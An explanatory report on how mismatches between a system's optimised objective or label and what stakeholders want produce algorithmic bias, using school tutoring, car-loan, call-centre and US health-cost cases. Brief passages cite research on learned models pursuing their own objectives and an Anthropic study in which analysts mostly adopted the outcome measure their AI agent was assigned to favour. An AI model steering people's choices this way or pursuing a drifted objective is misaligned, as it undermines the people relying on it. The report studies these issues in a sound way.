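# How gaps between optimised objectives and stakeholder goals produce algorithmic bias

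## Objectives, proxies and the people a system affects

Organisations now use software to help decide who gets a loan, a place on a hospital programme or a visit from a social worker. Most of these systems make predictions. Engineers gather records of past cases, fit a statistical model to them, and use the model to give each new case a score. An official or a fixed rule then turns that score into a decision. Researchers use the term algorithmic bias when such a system gives systematically worse results to some groups than to others, for instance by race, sex or income.

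Faulty code and prejudice can cause algorithmic bias, but it can also arise without either, from a specification gap. This is the difference between a system's objective and what the people concerned want from the system. The objective is the quantity the builders set the system to maximise or minimise, such as prediction error or expected clicks. It has to be measurable, and most of what people want from a school or a hospital is not, so the builders settle for something near it. If the gap is wider for one group than for another, the system can serve the first group worse even when it predicts accurately and runs exactly as its designers planned.

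The term "stakeholders" covers both a system's operator and the people it affects. The operator is the organisation that builds or uses the system and sets its objective. Affected people are those whose lives the system's outputs change, whether or not they use it or had a say in it.

### From a goal to a decision

Suppose a school can pay for maths tutoring for 40 of the 200 pupils in a year group. The head teacher wants to help those who are struggling, but no database has a column for "struggling". *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "problem formulation" for turning a broad goal like this into something a computer can handle. A critical part of problem formulation is choosing the target variable, the outcome the designers want the system to forecast.

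If the team defines struggling as "will fall short of the expected standard in maths by July", it loses part of its goal, because a pupil who will scrape through but dreads every lesson no longer counts. *Algorithmic bias* (Fazelpour and Danks, 2021) discusses a similar case in which universities predict "student success", which could mean grades, the respect of fellow students or salary after graduation. The choice can matter more to some groups than to others. If minority students face extra difficulties in their first year, a university that defines success by first-year grades will rate them lower than one that uses second-year grades.

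The team then needs a label, the recorded value in the data that stands for the target variable during training and testing. It picks whether each student passed last year's final exam. The exam result is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of one that is hard or impossible to measure. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) denotes the unobservable ideal target by Y* and the proxy outcomes available to analysts, each a reasonable stand-in, by Y₁ to Yₘ. There may also be an "impermissible proxy", something the system should not predict, such as race, gender or an outcome other than the intended one. A score can appear acceptable when tested against Y₁ while mostly tracking the impermissible proxy. For example, if the maths exam is full of long word problems, the school's system may predict fairly well which students speak another language at home.

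Two problems with labels are easy to confuse. The first, label bias, is a systematic difference between the label and the true outcome that varies with group membership. If teachers mark boys' coursework more harshly than girls' for the same work, the records will show a difference in ability that does not exist. The second, which the philosopher Eran Tal calls target specification bias, is a mismatch between the target variable as decision makers define it and as the labels represent it. This can happen even when the records are correct. For example, some pupils passed because they had tutoring last year. Their label, "pass", is true, but the school wants to know who would fail without help. A model can predict recorded outcomes accurately and still be wrong about what would have happened without intervention. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, write these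 two quantities as E(Y | X), the expected recorded outcome for people with characteristics X under past decisions, and E(Y(0) | X), the expected outcome had nobody intervened.

Training needs a loss function, a formula for how bad each wrong prediction is. The learning procedure adjusts the model to make the average loss on past cases as small as it can. A common choice is squared error, (Y − r)², where r is the prediction and Y is the label, here 1 for a fail and 0 for a pass. Say ten past pupils had the same attendance and the same earlier marks, and three of them failed. Giving all ten the score r produces a total loss of 3(1 − r)² + 7r², which is smallest at r = 0.3, the share who failed. In general, the score that minimises squared error is the average label among similar people. More data and better algorithms bring the score closer to that average, but they don't make the label a better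 measure of what the head teacher meant by struggling.

The loss function also determines how heavily each kind of mistake is penalised. Squared error gives the same penalty to a score of 0 for a pupil who fails as to a score of 1 for a pupil who passes. A school might well think the first mistake far worse, because it leaves a child without help. If so, squared error does not reflect the school's priorities, even if the label is flawless.

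The system gives each pupil a score. People often want scores to be calibrated across groups, meaning that people with the same score have the same average outcome whatever their group. For example, scores of 0.3 meet this standard if 30 per cent of the boys and 30 per cent of the girls who receive them go on to fail. Checking calibration is one kind of bias test, a statistical comparison of a system's scores, decisions or errors across groups. The "outcome" in such a test is normally the label, though, so scores can pass even when the label is an inaccurate measure of what one group needs. This happened with an American algorithm that predicted patients' health costs as a stand-in for their health needs.

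The decision rule comes last. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual rule, which is to act if the predicted risk R(x) is above a threshold t. The school has forty places, so it sets t to select the forty pupils with the highest predicted risk. But the pupils most likely to fail are not always those whom tutoring would help most. Suppose tutoring would cut one pupil's chance of failing from 80 to 75 per cent and another's from 50 to 20 per cent. Ranking pupils by their risk without tutoring, E(Y(0) | X), puts the first pupil ahead, while ranking them by the reduction in risk, E(Y(0) − Y(1) | X), where Y(1) is the outcome with tutoring, puts the second ahead.

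Liu and colleagues ask only that institutions choose openly between the two rules. They do not claim that the second is always right, and helping the neediest first fits ordinary ideas about need and desert. They do insist that accurate prediction does not guarantee better lives, and the results they collect from education are mixed. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, data-driven advising raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points, but the trial tested advising and data together, so it is unclear how much the predictions contributed. An observational study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropout suggested weak effects or none.

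### Two senses of bias

Fazelpour and Danks define algorithmic bias, in its most neutral sense, as systematic deviation in an algorithm's output, performance or impact relative to some norm. Whether an algorithm is biased, and in what sense, therefore depends on the norm. Predictions are statistically biased if they deviate systematically from the observed data, and morally biased if, for example, they depend in an illegitimate way on a student's gender.

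Statistical and moral bias can occur separately. If a university's racism has held some students back, a model that accurately reproduces the university's records is statistically unbiased, but using it to decide whom to admit would be morally biased. Conversely, many techniques for making systems fairer deliberately introduce statistical bias. Fazelpour and Danks think this distinction explains much of the dispute over COMPAS, an American tool that predicts reoffending. Its defenders mostly meant that it was statistically unbiased, while its critics meant that it was morally biased. Both can be right if the data record something unjust.

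They mostly use "bias" in the neutral sense. From here on, "bias" on its own has the moral sense, meaning that a system leaves some group systematically worse off than others in a way that is hard to justify. The compound terms (label bias, target specification bias, bias test) keep their statistical definitions, so finding label bias does not by itself establish a moral wrong. Examining the code alone is not enough to establish one either. That requires contextual analysis, the social and ethical study of who is affected in the setting where a system is used, what they want, and what a decision does to them. For example, a forecast of poor first-year grades may shut minority students out if the university uses it for admissions, but the same forecast may help them if the university uses it to offer support.

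### Whose goal the system misses

In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish direct from social alignment, which is a useful way to divide specification gaps. A system is directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, regardless of its effects on anyone else. It is socially aligned if its goals are consistent with those of society more broadly, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. The two can differ because of externalities, which are effects on people who did not agree to them and are not compensated.

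One of their invented cases illustrates the division between social and direct failures. Mark builds a recommendation model that maximises engagement on a social network, and it increases political polarisation. If he finds out and does not change course, the failure is social, because the model did what he wanted at other people's expense. If he is dismayed, the failure is direct, because he specified too narrow a goal and got side effects he never wanted. The software is the same in both versions, and the kind of failure depends on what the operator cares about, which nobody can determine from the code.

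The school's system can fail in both ways too. If the head wants to help struggling pupils but the places go to children who are merely bad at wordy exams, the system has failed its own operator. If the head instead wants a higher published pass rate, the system learns to pick pupils just below the pass mark. The weakest pupils then get nothing, but the pass rate rises, so the head has nothing to fix.

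Korinek and Balwit divide direct alignment into three steps: determining the goal, conveying it to the system, and implementing it. It can be hard to say which step failed. They describe a résumé-screening tool whose designer leaves out race to avoid racial bias, but the system detects race through names, addresses and colleges. They class this as an implementation failure because nobody corrected the biased training data. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, discuss a similar tool that Amazon built, which gave lower ratings to résumés containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain". They call this a misspecification, because Amazon wanted strong candidates but its engineers trained the model to favour candidates who resembled people the company had already hired. Misspecification is the better diagnosis for cases like these because it locates the fault in what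 the label stood for, and so suggests what to change.

Social alignment is harder because people within a society disagree. Korinek and Balwit accept Kenneth Arrow's proof that no method short of dictatorship will reliably combine individual preferences into a complete and rational social ranking. They instead use a partial ranking, limited to choices on which people generally agree, such as not actively discriminating against minorities. This is sensible, but it leaves many choices unranked. People disagree in good faith about whether tutoring should go to the pupils at most risk or to those who would gain most, so on this account neither choice makes the school's system socially misaligned.

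In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, the philosopher Travis LaCroix (2026) borrows a model from economics in which a principal delegates a task to an agent. When the agent is an AI system, he argues, things go wrong along three axes. The objectives axis concerns how well the formal objective captures the principal's true goal, the information axis how far people can observe and verify what the system does, and the principals axis whose goals count. He divides people into "shareholders", who include developers, companies, regulators and users, and "stakeholders", who are only those a system affects. This report uses "stakeholders" more broadly.

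A system can therefore be well aligned for one party and badly aligned for another at the same time, so the question of whether it is aligned has no answer unless it specifies for whom. The pass-rate system is aligned for the head but misaligned for the weakest pupils. The axes also interact, as they do when police forces train crime forecasts on their own arrest records, but progress on one need not bring progress on the others. For example, if the school published its scoring formula, the same children would still go without.

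Although an exact measurement of misalignment may well be out of reach, the school could talk to thirty pupils whom the system ranked as safe and find out whether some of them are struggling to follow lessons. A slower, more labour-intensive measure of the same thing can reveal a gap, and show whom it hurts most, without anyone having written down the true objective. LaCroix therefore goes too far when he argues that, for sufficiently complex objectives, nobody can measure the degree of misalignment even in principle. He reasons that measuring it would require a formal statement of the true objective, and that anyone who had one would simply use it.

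AI alignment researchers call part of this problem outer alignment. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines the outer alignment problem as closing the gap between the loss function and the goal its programmers intended. The paper contrasts this with inner alignment, which concerns a trained model that has come to pursue an objective of its own. Its toy example is an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red, and afterwards heads for anything red. LaCroix equates his objectives axis roughly with outer alignment, which also closely matches the direct kind of specification gap. Outer alignment doesn't cover the social kind, because its definition mentions only the programmers' goal. A pass-rate system that does what its makers intended therefore has no outer alignment problem.

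### Bias without a specification gap

Plenty of bias has other causes, the most familiar being unrepresentative samples. Stinson's *Fuck the Algorithm* (2022) cites the finding that facial recognition systems were an order of magnitude less accurate at determining gender for Black women than for white men, which researchers attribute to a shortage of Black and female faces in the training data. Correct classification was the right objective for every group, so more pictures of the underrepresented groups would help. With a specification gap, more data of the same kind only makes the wrong estimate more precise.

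Coding errors are even easier to explain. If a script at the school treats missing marks as zeros, it will flag every child who changed schools in the spring, and correcting the script fixes the problem.

Deliberate discrimination is harder to classify. If a head teacher receives a sound list and crosses off the pupils from one housing estate, the bias comes from the head's decision and not from the objective. If the head builds the exclusion into the objective, there is a gap between that objective and what those families want, but pointing to the gap adds little because the head's intent already explains the bias. Rudner and Toner likewise warn that a system with a well-specified objective can do harm if its designer is malicious or merely indifferent. They measure specification against the designer's wishes alone, so their definition does not count indifference to affected people as a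 specification failure, whereas the social kind of gap includes it.

Some biased procedures optimise nothing. Stinson recounts that in the 2020–21 school year, school boards in the Toronto area assigned children to online classes in alphabetical order. The boards were slow to hire enough teachers, so the classes at the end of the alphabet had none, and pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, started two weeks late. Stinson calculates from the 2000 US census that 6.8 per cent of Asian and Pacific Islander people had surnames beginning with X, Y or Z, against 0.75 per cent of white people. The ordering did no harm until teachers ran short. Stinson once supervised a university exam where alphabetical order had put about 80 students with Z surnames in one hall, all but one of them Asian, but this did not disadvantage them because the hall had the same desks and lighting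 as the others.

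## How teams choose what a system will predict

Most specification gaps arise in ordinary, well-meant work. A team has a broad goal, a deadline and whatever data its organisation holds, and it settles on a target variable it can predict. Much of what researchers know about this comes from joining such teams or interviewing their members.

### A car-loan project

Passi and Barocas (2019) give the most detailed account in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*. One of them spent six months of 2017 as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce company and conducted more than 50 interviews during that time. They follow a project at a subsidiary they call CarCorp, which collected the details of people who wanted a car loan but had poor credit or little credit history, and sold these details, known as leads, to car dealers. CarCorp's managers wanted to improve the "quality" of the leads so that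 dealers would keep buying them.

Staff disagreed about what made a lead good. Some tied quality to the applicant's salary, others to whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, so it had to be someone the dealer could finance. Dealers had different approval rules, so the team first set out to match each lead to the dealer most likely to approve financing. That required records of past approvals. CarCorp had processed close to two million leads in 2017 alone, but few dealers told it whom they had approved, because they had little to gain from sharing this.

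The team turned to credit scores instead. It had scores for only about a tenth of its leads. These came as ranges, such as 476–525, because American law barred CarCorp from getting exact scores from credit bureaus without each person's consent. Suppliers also used different, overlapping ranges. Then the business analysts pointed out that, according to market research and trade lore, a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chance of a loan. The team made the target variable whether a person's score was above 500.

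The team chose this version because CarCorp had some data for it and because two classes were easier to handle than a mix of ranges. But people in the 476–525 range could fall into either class, and the best models did barely better than random guessing. The team considered buying a commercial dataset but could not tell whether it would help without paying for it first. Two months later, the company halted the project.

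By then the team was using a credit-score range as a proxy for a dealer's decision, which was a proxy for whether someone could get finance, which was itself a proxy for the quality of the lead. Each substitution was reasonable, but together they changed who would get an offer. Matching gave almost everyone a chance with some dealer, while the cut-off excluded a person with a score of 480 even if dealers had financed people like that before. Passi and Barocas do not conclude that matching was fairer. It would have copied the dealers' past preferences, including their prejudices, whereas a cut-off might have led dealers to consider people they used to pass over. The better choice depends on whether one cares more about borrowers' chances or about correcting dealers' biases.

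Passi and Barocas report that nobody on the CarCorp team explicitly debated the ethics of the system, and that data, cost and business needs shaped it far more than anyone's moral views did. This was one project, and it never produced a working model, so nobody can say whom it would have hurt. But Passi and Barocas saw similar dynamics in several other projects at the company, and nothing suggests that the CarCorp team was unusually careless.

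### Making do with the data at hand

Guerdan and colleagues looked for the same process elsewhere, interviewing eight data scientists in education and seven in healthcare in late 2023. Each described a past project and then worked through an invented one, such as deciding what to predict to find "academically at-risk" students. The researchers call what they found "bricolage", the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's word for making do with whatever is at hand. The interviewees weighed whether the target variable captured the intended concept, how well a model could predict it, how simple it was, what it cost to set up and maintain, and how easily it would transfer to other places.

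When these conflicted, the interviewees tended to compromise on the concept rather than on prediction. One would not go ahead with a project unless the model scored at least 0.7 on AU-ROC, a common measure of the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5. No single number measures how well a target variable captures a concept, so that standard is easier to relax. Another interviewee wanted to predict complications of diabetes and began with heart disease, but it proved hard to predict. They switched to kidney function, which was closely tied to the measurements already in the model. The aim was only to demonstrate a method, and the interviewee said they would have been stricter in a clinic. In a hospital, the same switch would mean that patients likely to develop heart disease no longer counted as high-risk.

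The interviewee with the 0.7 cut-off also tried to measure the "academic work ethic" of first-year university students. The model predicted each student's grades from standardised test scores, and students whose real grades fell short of the prediction counted as lacking work ethic. The results matched which students later stayed on and graduated. Guerdan and colleagues treat this as evidence that the measure was valid, but it is weak evidence, because a student who works nights to pay the rent may also get lower grades than her test scores predict and be more likely to drop out. The measure does not distinguish her from a lazy student, and that mistake would fall mostly on poorer students.

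Some teams were more careful. One built an accurate model to flag patients at risk of coeliac disease, but a team member then realised that it had learned only from patients whom doctors had already found ill enough to test. The clinic wanted to use it on everyone, so the team dropped the project. The study included only fifteen people, all from the researchers' own networks, so it cannot show how often this happens. Many of them were also very experienced, and less experienced teams may well do worse.

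The people who will use a system might catch such problems, but Sivaraman, Buck and colleagues (2025) note in *Tempo* that most studies with decision-makers take place only after a team has finished the model. One case they review is a tool for screening reports of child maltreatment in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Screeners cared most about immediate danger to a child, while the tool predicted longer-term risk from the available administrative records. Its developers had built it without much input from the screeners, who then had to guess the reasons for surprising scores. The paper's software, also called Tempo, lets a team quickly try out different target variables and show them to experts before committing to one.

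Developers differ widely in how much weight they give fairness in these choices. In interviews reported in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), some put fairness first. Others said they would deliver on time and tell the client that some fairness problems remained, and a few ranked fairness last, behind the deadline.

Law can make fairness work routine. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors in American finance. Every interviewee at a lender covered by fair-lending law described a dedicated team for preventing discrimination, which the paper attributes mainly to regulators who inspect lenders whether or not anyone has complained. Staff check whether a model's inputs are stand-ins for race or sex, and they test the riskiest models for worse results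 among protected groups. However, checking inputs does not test the choice of target variable, so a lender could approve every input to a model that predicts the wrong thing. The law also covers only institutions that provide credit directly, so it would probably not have applied to CarCorp, which only sold leads.

Data scientists now hand some of these choices to language models. Zhang and Coston asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write prediction code for child welfare, healthcare and job training. In each case the agency needed to know how people would fare without help, but its records included people who had received help. Without a hint about this problem, the newer models, tested in September 2026, wrote suitable code in 78 per cent of the job-training responses, 23 per cent of the child-welfare ones and 2 per cent of the healthcare ones. They often mentioned the problem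 without fixing it. A plain description of how the help affected outcomes, and of when the agency would use the predictions, raised the figure to at least 99 per cent in all three settings. The danger is that nobody will provide this description and that people will accept the model's first suggestion. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic study in which 92 per cent of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly assigned to favour.

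### Checking that a measure captures the concept

The measures in these projects lacked what social scientists call construct validity, the extent to which a measure captures the concept, or "construct", that it stands for. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that many of the harms people blame on algorithms come from a mismatch between construct and measure. To find such mismatches, they set out checks on seven aspects of construct validity and a separate check on reliability, meaning whether a measure gives the same result when repeated.

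Suppose a call centre wants to hire people who will do the job well. It trains a model on current staff, with supervisors' ratings from 1 to 5 as the label. The checks would then look like this:

| Check | What the call centre would ask |
|---|---|
| Test–retest reliability | If a worker's performance has not changed, does the supervisor give the same rating a month later? |
| Face validity | Do the ratings look plausible to people who know the staff? |
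| Content validity | Do they cover the whole job, including helping new colleagues? |
| Convergent validity | Do they agree with sound measures of the same thing, such as the share of problems solved on the first call? |
| Discriminant validity | Do they track something else, such as accent or friendship with the supervisor? |
| Predictive validity | Do they predict related facts that played no part in the rating, such as later complaints? |
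| Hypothesis validity | Do they fit what people already believe about the job, for instance that new staff improve with practice? |
| Consequential validity | What happens to staff and applicants once the company hires on this basis? |

The supervisor's ratings might look sensible until someone compares workers who solve 80 per cent of problems on the first call. Those on the day shift, when the supervisor works, average 4.2, while those on the night shift average 3.5. The ratings partly measure how often she sees people working, and if most of the night staff are recent immigrants, the model will learn to mark down applicants like them. The usual test of accuracy would miss this because it compares the model's predictions with more ratings from the same supervisor.

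Agreement between two measures can also mislead. Jacobs and Wallach point out that scores from COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending, would probably agree with scores from other tools that also count arrests as crimes. In the call centre, a deputy's ratings might match the supervisor's only because he relies on her judgement.

Jacobs and Wallach's closest real example is a set of American models that rate teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores. One respected New York teacher with over 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, which suggests that the model was measuring something other than his teaching. Another study they cite found that one such system consistently gave lower scores to teachers in schools with more non-white and poorer pupils. They think it far more likely that these scores reflect existing inequality than that better teachers avoid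 those schools. Some school districts used such scores to decide which teachers kept their jobs.

Jacobs and Wallach want teams to state and test their assumptions before they use a measure. Guerdan and colleagues doubt that strict top-down planning will work where people must reuse old data, and suggest that teams instead agree on minimum standards for each criterion before they start. The two positions can be combined, because a team can improvise its target variable and still check it before anyone relies on it, as the coeliac team in effect did. Minimum standards would help most with the habit of giving up validity for a better accuracy score, provided the team is willing to abandon a project that falls short.

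The company has to define good performance itself, because the checks cannot determine it. For example, if managers want short calls and customers want their problems solved, the company has to decide how much weight to give each goal.

### Weights, constraints and the limits of the decision

Decisions like that one arise throughout mathematical optimisation, which means using a formula to pick the best available option. In *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023) find value judgments in each of its parts: the objective, the constraints that any acceptable option must meet, and the decision variables, which are the things the decision-maker can change.

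Laufer and colleagues give the example of a housing developer who must include a minimum number of low-rent homes. To illustrate with invented figures, a developer building 100 flats might make £50,000 on each ordinary flat and £10,000 on each low-rent one. With x low-rent flats, the profit in thousands of pounds is 50(100 − x) + 10x, or 5,000 − 40x. If the city sets a constraint of at least 20 low-rent flats, the most profitable choice is exactly 20. Laufer and colleagues note that constraints often lead to the bare minimum, since they give no reason to exceed it.

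The city could instead build the flats itself and give low-rent flats a weight w in the objective, maximising 5,000 − 40x + wx, where x is the number of low-rent flats. The best plan has no low-rent flats if w is below 40, and all 100 are low-rent if w is above 40. The weight is the profit, in thousands of pounds, that the city would give up for one more low-rent flat. Data can inform that figure, but somebody still has to choose it, just as somebody has to choose what a label should stand for.

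Swapping the objective and the constraint can matter just as much. A private bus company may maximise profit subject to a minimum level of service in poor neighbourhoods, while a public agency may maximise access subject to a budget. Both consider access and money, but poor neighbourhoods could get very different services.

The boundary of the decision, meaning what the model treats as open to change, is easier to overlook. Laufer and colleagues describe a transport authority that first decides how many lanes to reserve for shared cars and then looks for the best toll. Because each choice affects the other, the best toll for that number of lanes may be a poor choice overall. They also warn against treating "optimal" as a moral justification, because any decision is optimal under some choice of objective and constraints. The school in the earlier example could rank its pupils perfectly for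 a fixed forty tutoring places, even though the head might have been able to pay for sixty.

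## Predicting health costs instead of health needs

The American health-cost algorithm mentioned earlier is the best-documented case of a poorly chosen label. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that it gave Black patients the same scores as healthier white patients, even though it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Outside researchers usually see only a commercial algorithm's outputs, but this team also had its inputs, its objective and the patients' later medical records, so they could work out where the bias came from. The algorithm was typical of tools that, by industry estimates, American health organisations apply to about 200 million people a year.

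### Choosing patients for extra care

Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes for people with complex illnesses. These programmes give patients a dedicated team of nurses, extra appointments with a primary care doctor and better coordination between the people treating them. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use algorithms to decide which patients to offer them to.

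The study took place at a large academic hospital, where the algorithm gave each patient a risk score during the programme's enrolment period. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who received further information about them and considered whether they would benefit from the programme.

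The algorithm was trained to predict a patient's total medical spending from the previous year's insurance claims. Its inputs included age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs, but not race. The hospital wanted to find people with complex health needs, so spending was a proxy for need.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as white, using records from 2013 to 2015. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so a lack of it cannot explain the results. Commercial plans covered 71 per cent of the patients, and Medicare, the federal programme mainly for people over 65, covered the rest.

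### Equal costs, unequal illness

The researchers first checked whether the scores were calibrated for cost across race. If C is a patient's cost in the following year and R is the score, calibration requires E(C | R, Black) = E(C | R, white). The two averages were close, so the algorithm looked fair by this test. At the median score, costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5 per cent of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059.

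When the comparison used illness instead of cost, Black patients at the 97th percentile of risk scores, the cutoff for automatic qualification, had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, while white patients had 3.8. Black patients therefore typically had to be sicker than white patients to qualify automatically.

A count of conditions is an imperfect measure of illness because it relies on diagnoses, and people who seldom see a doctor may have unrecorded illnesses. Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024) make this point about diabetes in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, where they explain that a model trained on whether a doctor has ever diagnosed someone could underestimate the risk in groups with less access to care. If Black patients' illnesses more often went unrecorded, the true gap at the hospital was wider than one condition.

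Obermeyer and colleagues also had laboratory results and blood pressure readings, which depend less on a doctor's diagnosis. At the same score, Black patients had worse diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol, than White patients. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher. From earlier medical studies, the researchers calculated that the blood pressure gap implies a 7.6 per cent difference in mortality and the blood sugar gap a 30 per cent difference.

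The cause was a difference in spending. Black patients' care cost an average of $1,801 less per year than that of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Among patients with the same specific conditions, the gap was still $1,144. Comparing overall averages would have hidden this, because Black patients were sicker, with an average of 1.9 conditions against 1.2, and so cost more overall, at $8,442 a year against $7,540.

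Suppose, for example, that care costs $10,000 a year for a white patient with three conditions and $8,200 for an equally ill Black patient, and that each further condition adds $1,800. A model that predicts cost accurately will then give a white patient with three conditions the same score as a Black patient with four.

Obermeyer and colleagues could not tell from the data why less money was spent on Black patients, but they describe two likely explanations. Black patients are more likely to be poor, and poorer patients may struggle to reach a clinic, get time off work or find childcare, even when they have insurance. Race can also affect care directly, through discrimination or a lack of trust between patients and doctors. In one trial they cite, Black patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when randomly assigned a Black doctor. The pattern of spending at the hospital fits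 either explanation. Black patients had lower costs for specialists and planned hospital surgery than white patients, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, which would make sense if they often got treatment late.

The algorithm was biased even though race was not one of its inputs. Its inputs included each patient's past costs and procedures, which reflected how much care that patient had been able to get. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes how a growing number of medical specialties have stopped using race in their clinical tools, but that reform would not have changed this algorithm.

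To estimate how far the bias affected access to the programme, the researchers ran a simulation that swapped healthier white patients above the 97th percentile for sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients above the cut-off rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The swaps used illnesses recorded in the year the algorithm was forecasting, data that no model could have in advance. The 46.5 per cent figure is therefore better treated as a measure of how badly the scores matched illness, though people often quote it as what a better algorithm would achieve.

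### Changing the label

To get a more realistic idea of what a different label could do, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way, again without race. One predicted total cost, another predicted "avoidable" cost, meaning the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. They trained the models on two thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. For the 3 per cent of patients each model scored highest, the table shows their share of all costs and illness, and how many of them were Black.

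| Label | Total costs captured | Avoidable costs captured | Active chronic conditions captured | Black patients in top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model predicted its own label best, but Obermeyer and colleagues emphasise that all three also predicted the other two outcomes reasonably well, so a developer could have justified any of them. Yet the share of Black patients in the top group was nearly twice as high under the chronic-conditions model as under the total-cost model. The chronic-conditions model's top group also accounted for about a quarter less of total spending, which might matter to an insurer.

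Doctors did little to make up for the bad label, although they reviewed patients and had more information than the score alone. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 per cent were Black. Drawing patients at random from among those with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, and the difference was not statistically significant. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have raised the share to 26.9 per cent. So the hospital could have removed much of the bias while keeping the cost score, but only by giving doctors a separate prediction of illness. Enrolment depended not only on doctors but also on administrative rules, such as whether the patient lived in a nursing home.

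The researchers contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on national data covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers then worked with the company to replace the cost label with an index combining health and cost, without changing the inputs or the training process. The excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758 conditions.

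The company's result is good evidence that the problem went well beyond one hospital and that a new label could fix most of it. However, the result covers only the scores, and nobody tested whether patients' health improved. The researchers wrote in 2019 that they hoped to include the improvements in a later version of the product. There appears to be no public confirmation that this happened.

### Whether cost was the wrong thing to predict

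The manufacturer's original choice was understandable. The programme was partly meant to save money, and it is reasonable to look for savings among the patients who will cost the most. On this view, the algorithm did roughly what its operator wanted, and any failure was social in Korinek and Balwit's sense.

The retraining experiment undermines part of this defence. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, care programmes mainly work by preventing sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. A hospital concerned only with money should therefore have cared more about avoidable costs than total costs, and a model trained on avoidable costs captured more of them than the model trained on total costs (21.5 per cent against 18.7). It also raised the share of Black patients selected from 14.1 to 21.0 per cent, more than half of the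 way to the chronic-conditions model's 26.7 per cent. Much of the bias therefore came from a label that served even the operator's financial goal rather badly. The rest depends on how much the hospital should value treating illness over saving money.

Care teams cannot prevent every emergency labelled "avoidable", and it is uncertain how much money these programmes save. *Improving Risk Stratification Using AI and Social Determinants of Health* warns that apparent savings may come from regression to the mean. People whom a programme selects after an unusually expensive year tend to cost less the next year, whether or not anyone helps them.

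Need is itself a proxy for benefit, as it was with the school's tutoring places. Health systems assume that the people with the greatest needs would benefit most, which Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge but do not test. A patient with five well-controlled conditions might gain far less from a nurse's phone calls than someone with one badly controlled condition.

The study shows that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same scores, but not whether they would have gained more from the programme. They probably would have, because regular attention from nurses and doctors can improve high blood pressure and poorly controlled diabetes.

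Predicting benefit directly might not solve the problem either. Coots and colleagues discuss a lung cancer model that estimates how many years of life a person would gain from screening. Black Americans have a lower average life expectancy, which researchers attribute to social conditions such as income and where people live. Such a model may therefore give Black patients lower priority because they tend to die earlier of other causes, which would reproduce an existing inequality much as the cost model did.

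Coots and colleagues also criticise attempts to make algorithms fair by selecting equal shares of each racial group. If one group is at higher risk, equal shares can leave out people who would benefit and include others who would not. Their argument is a good reason not to treat 26.7 per cent, or any other figure, as the correct share of Black patients. It does not weaken the study's main finding, because that finding comes from comparing how ill people with the same score were. Coots and colleagues also treat the algorithm as a clear example of label bias.

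### Health-risk scores since 2019

Obermeyer and colleagues could not publish the patients' records, but they released a synthetic dataset that imitates them. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) used this dataset to train two models to predict future costs. One model used 150 inputs, including demographic details and past spending, and the other used only the 128 inputs that described the patient's current health. They then counted how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic diseases the following year.

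The model with fewer inputs found more of these high-need patients, and selected more Black patients, however many places the programme had. Past spending helps predict future spending partly because it indicates who gets care, which is information that a hospital looking for sick people should ignore. An organisation without data on health outcomes might therefore reduce the bias by removing some inputs, even if it has to keep cost as the label.

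*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) used the 2019 study's data to test a method for spotting a biased label. With a sample of only 1,024 records, balanced by race, the method could identify which of the three labels produced the least bias. This could help a team compare labels before building a full model. Neither of these studies is an independent replication, since both reused data from the original study, and the manufacturer's analysis of its own patients comes closest to one.

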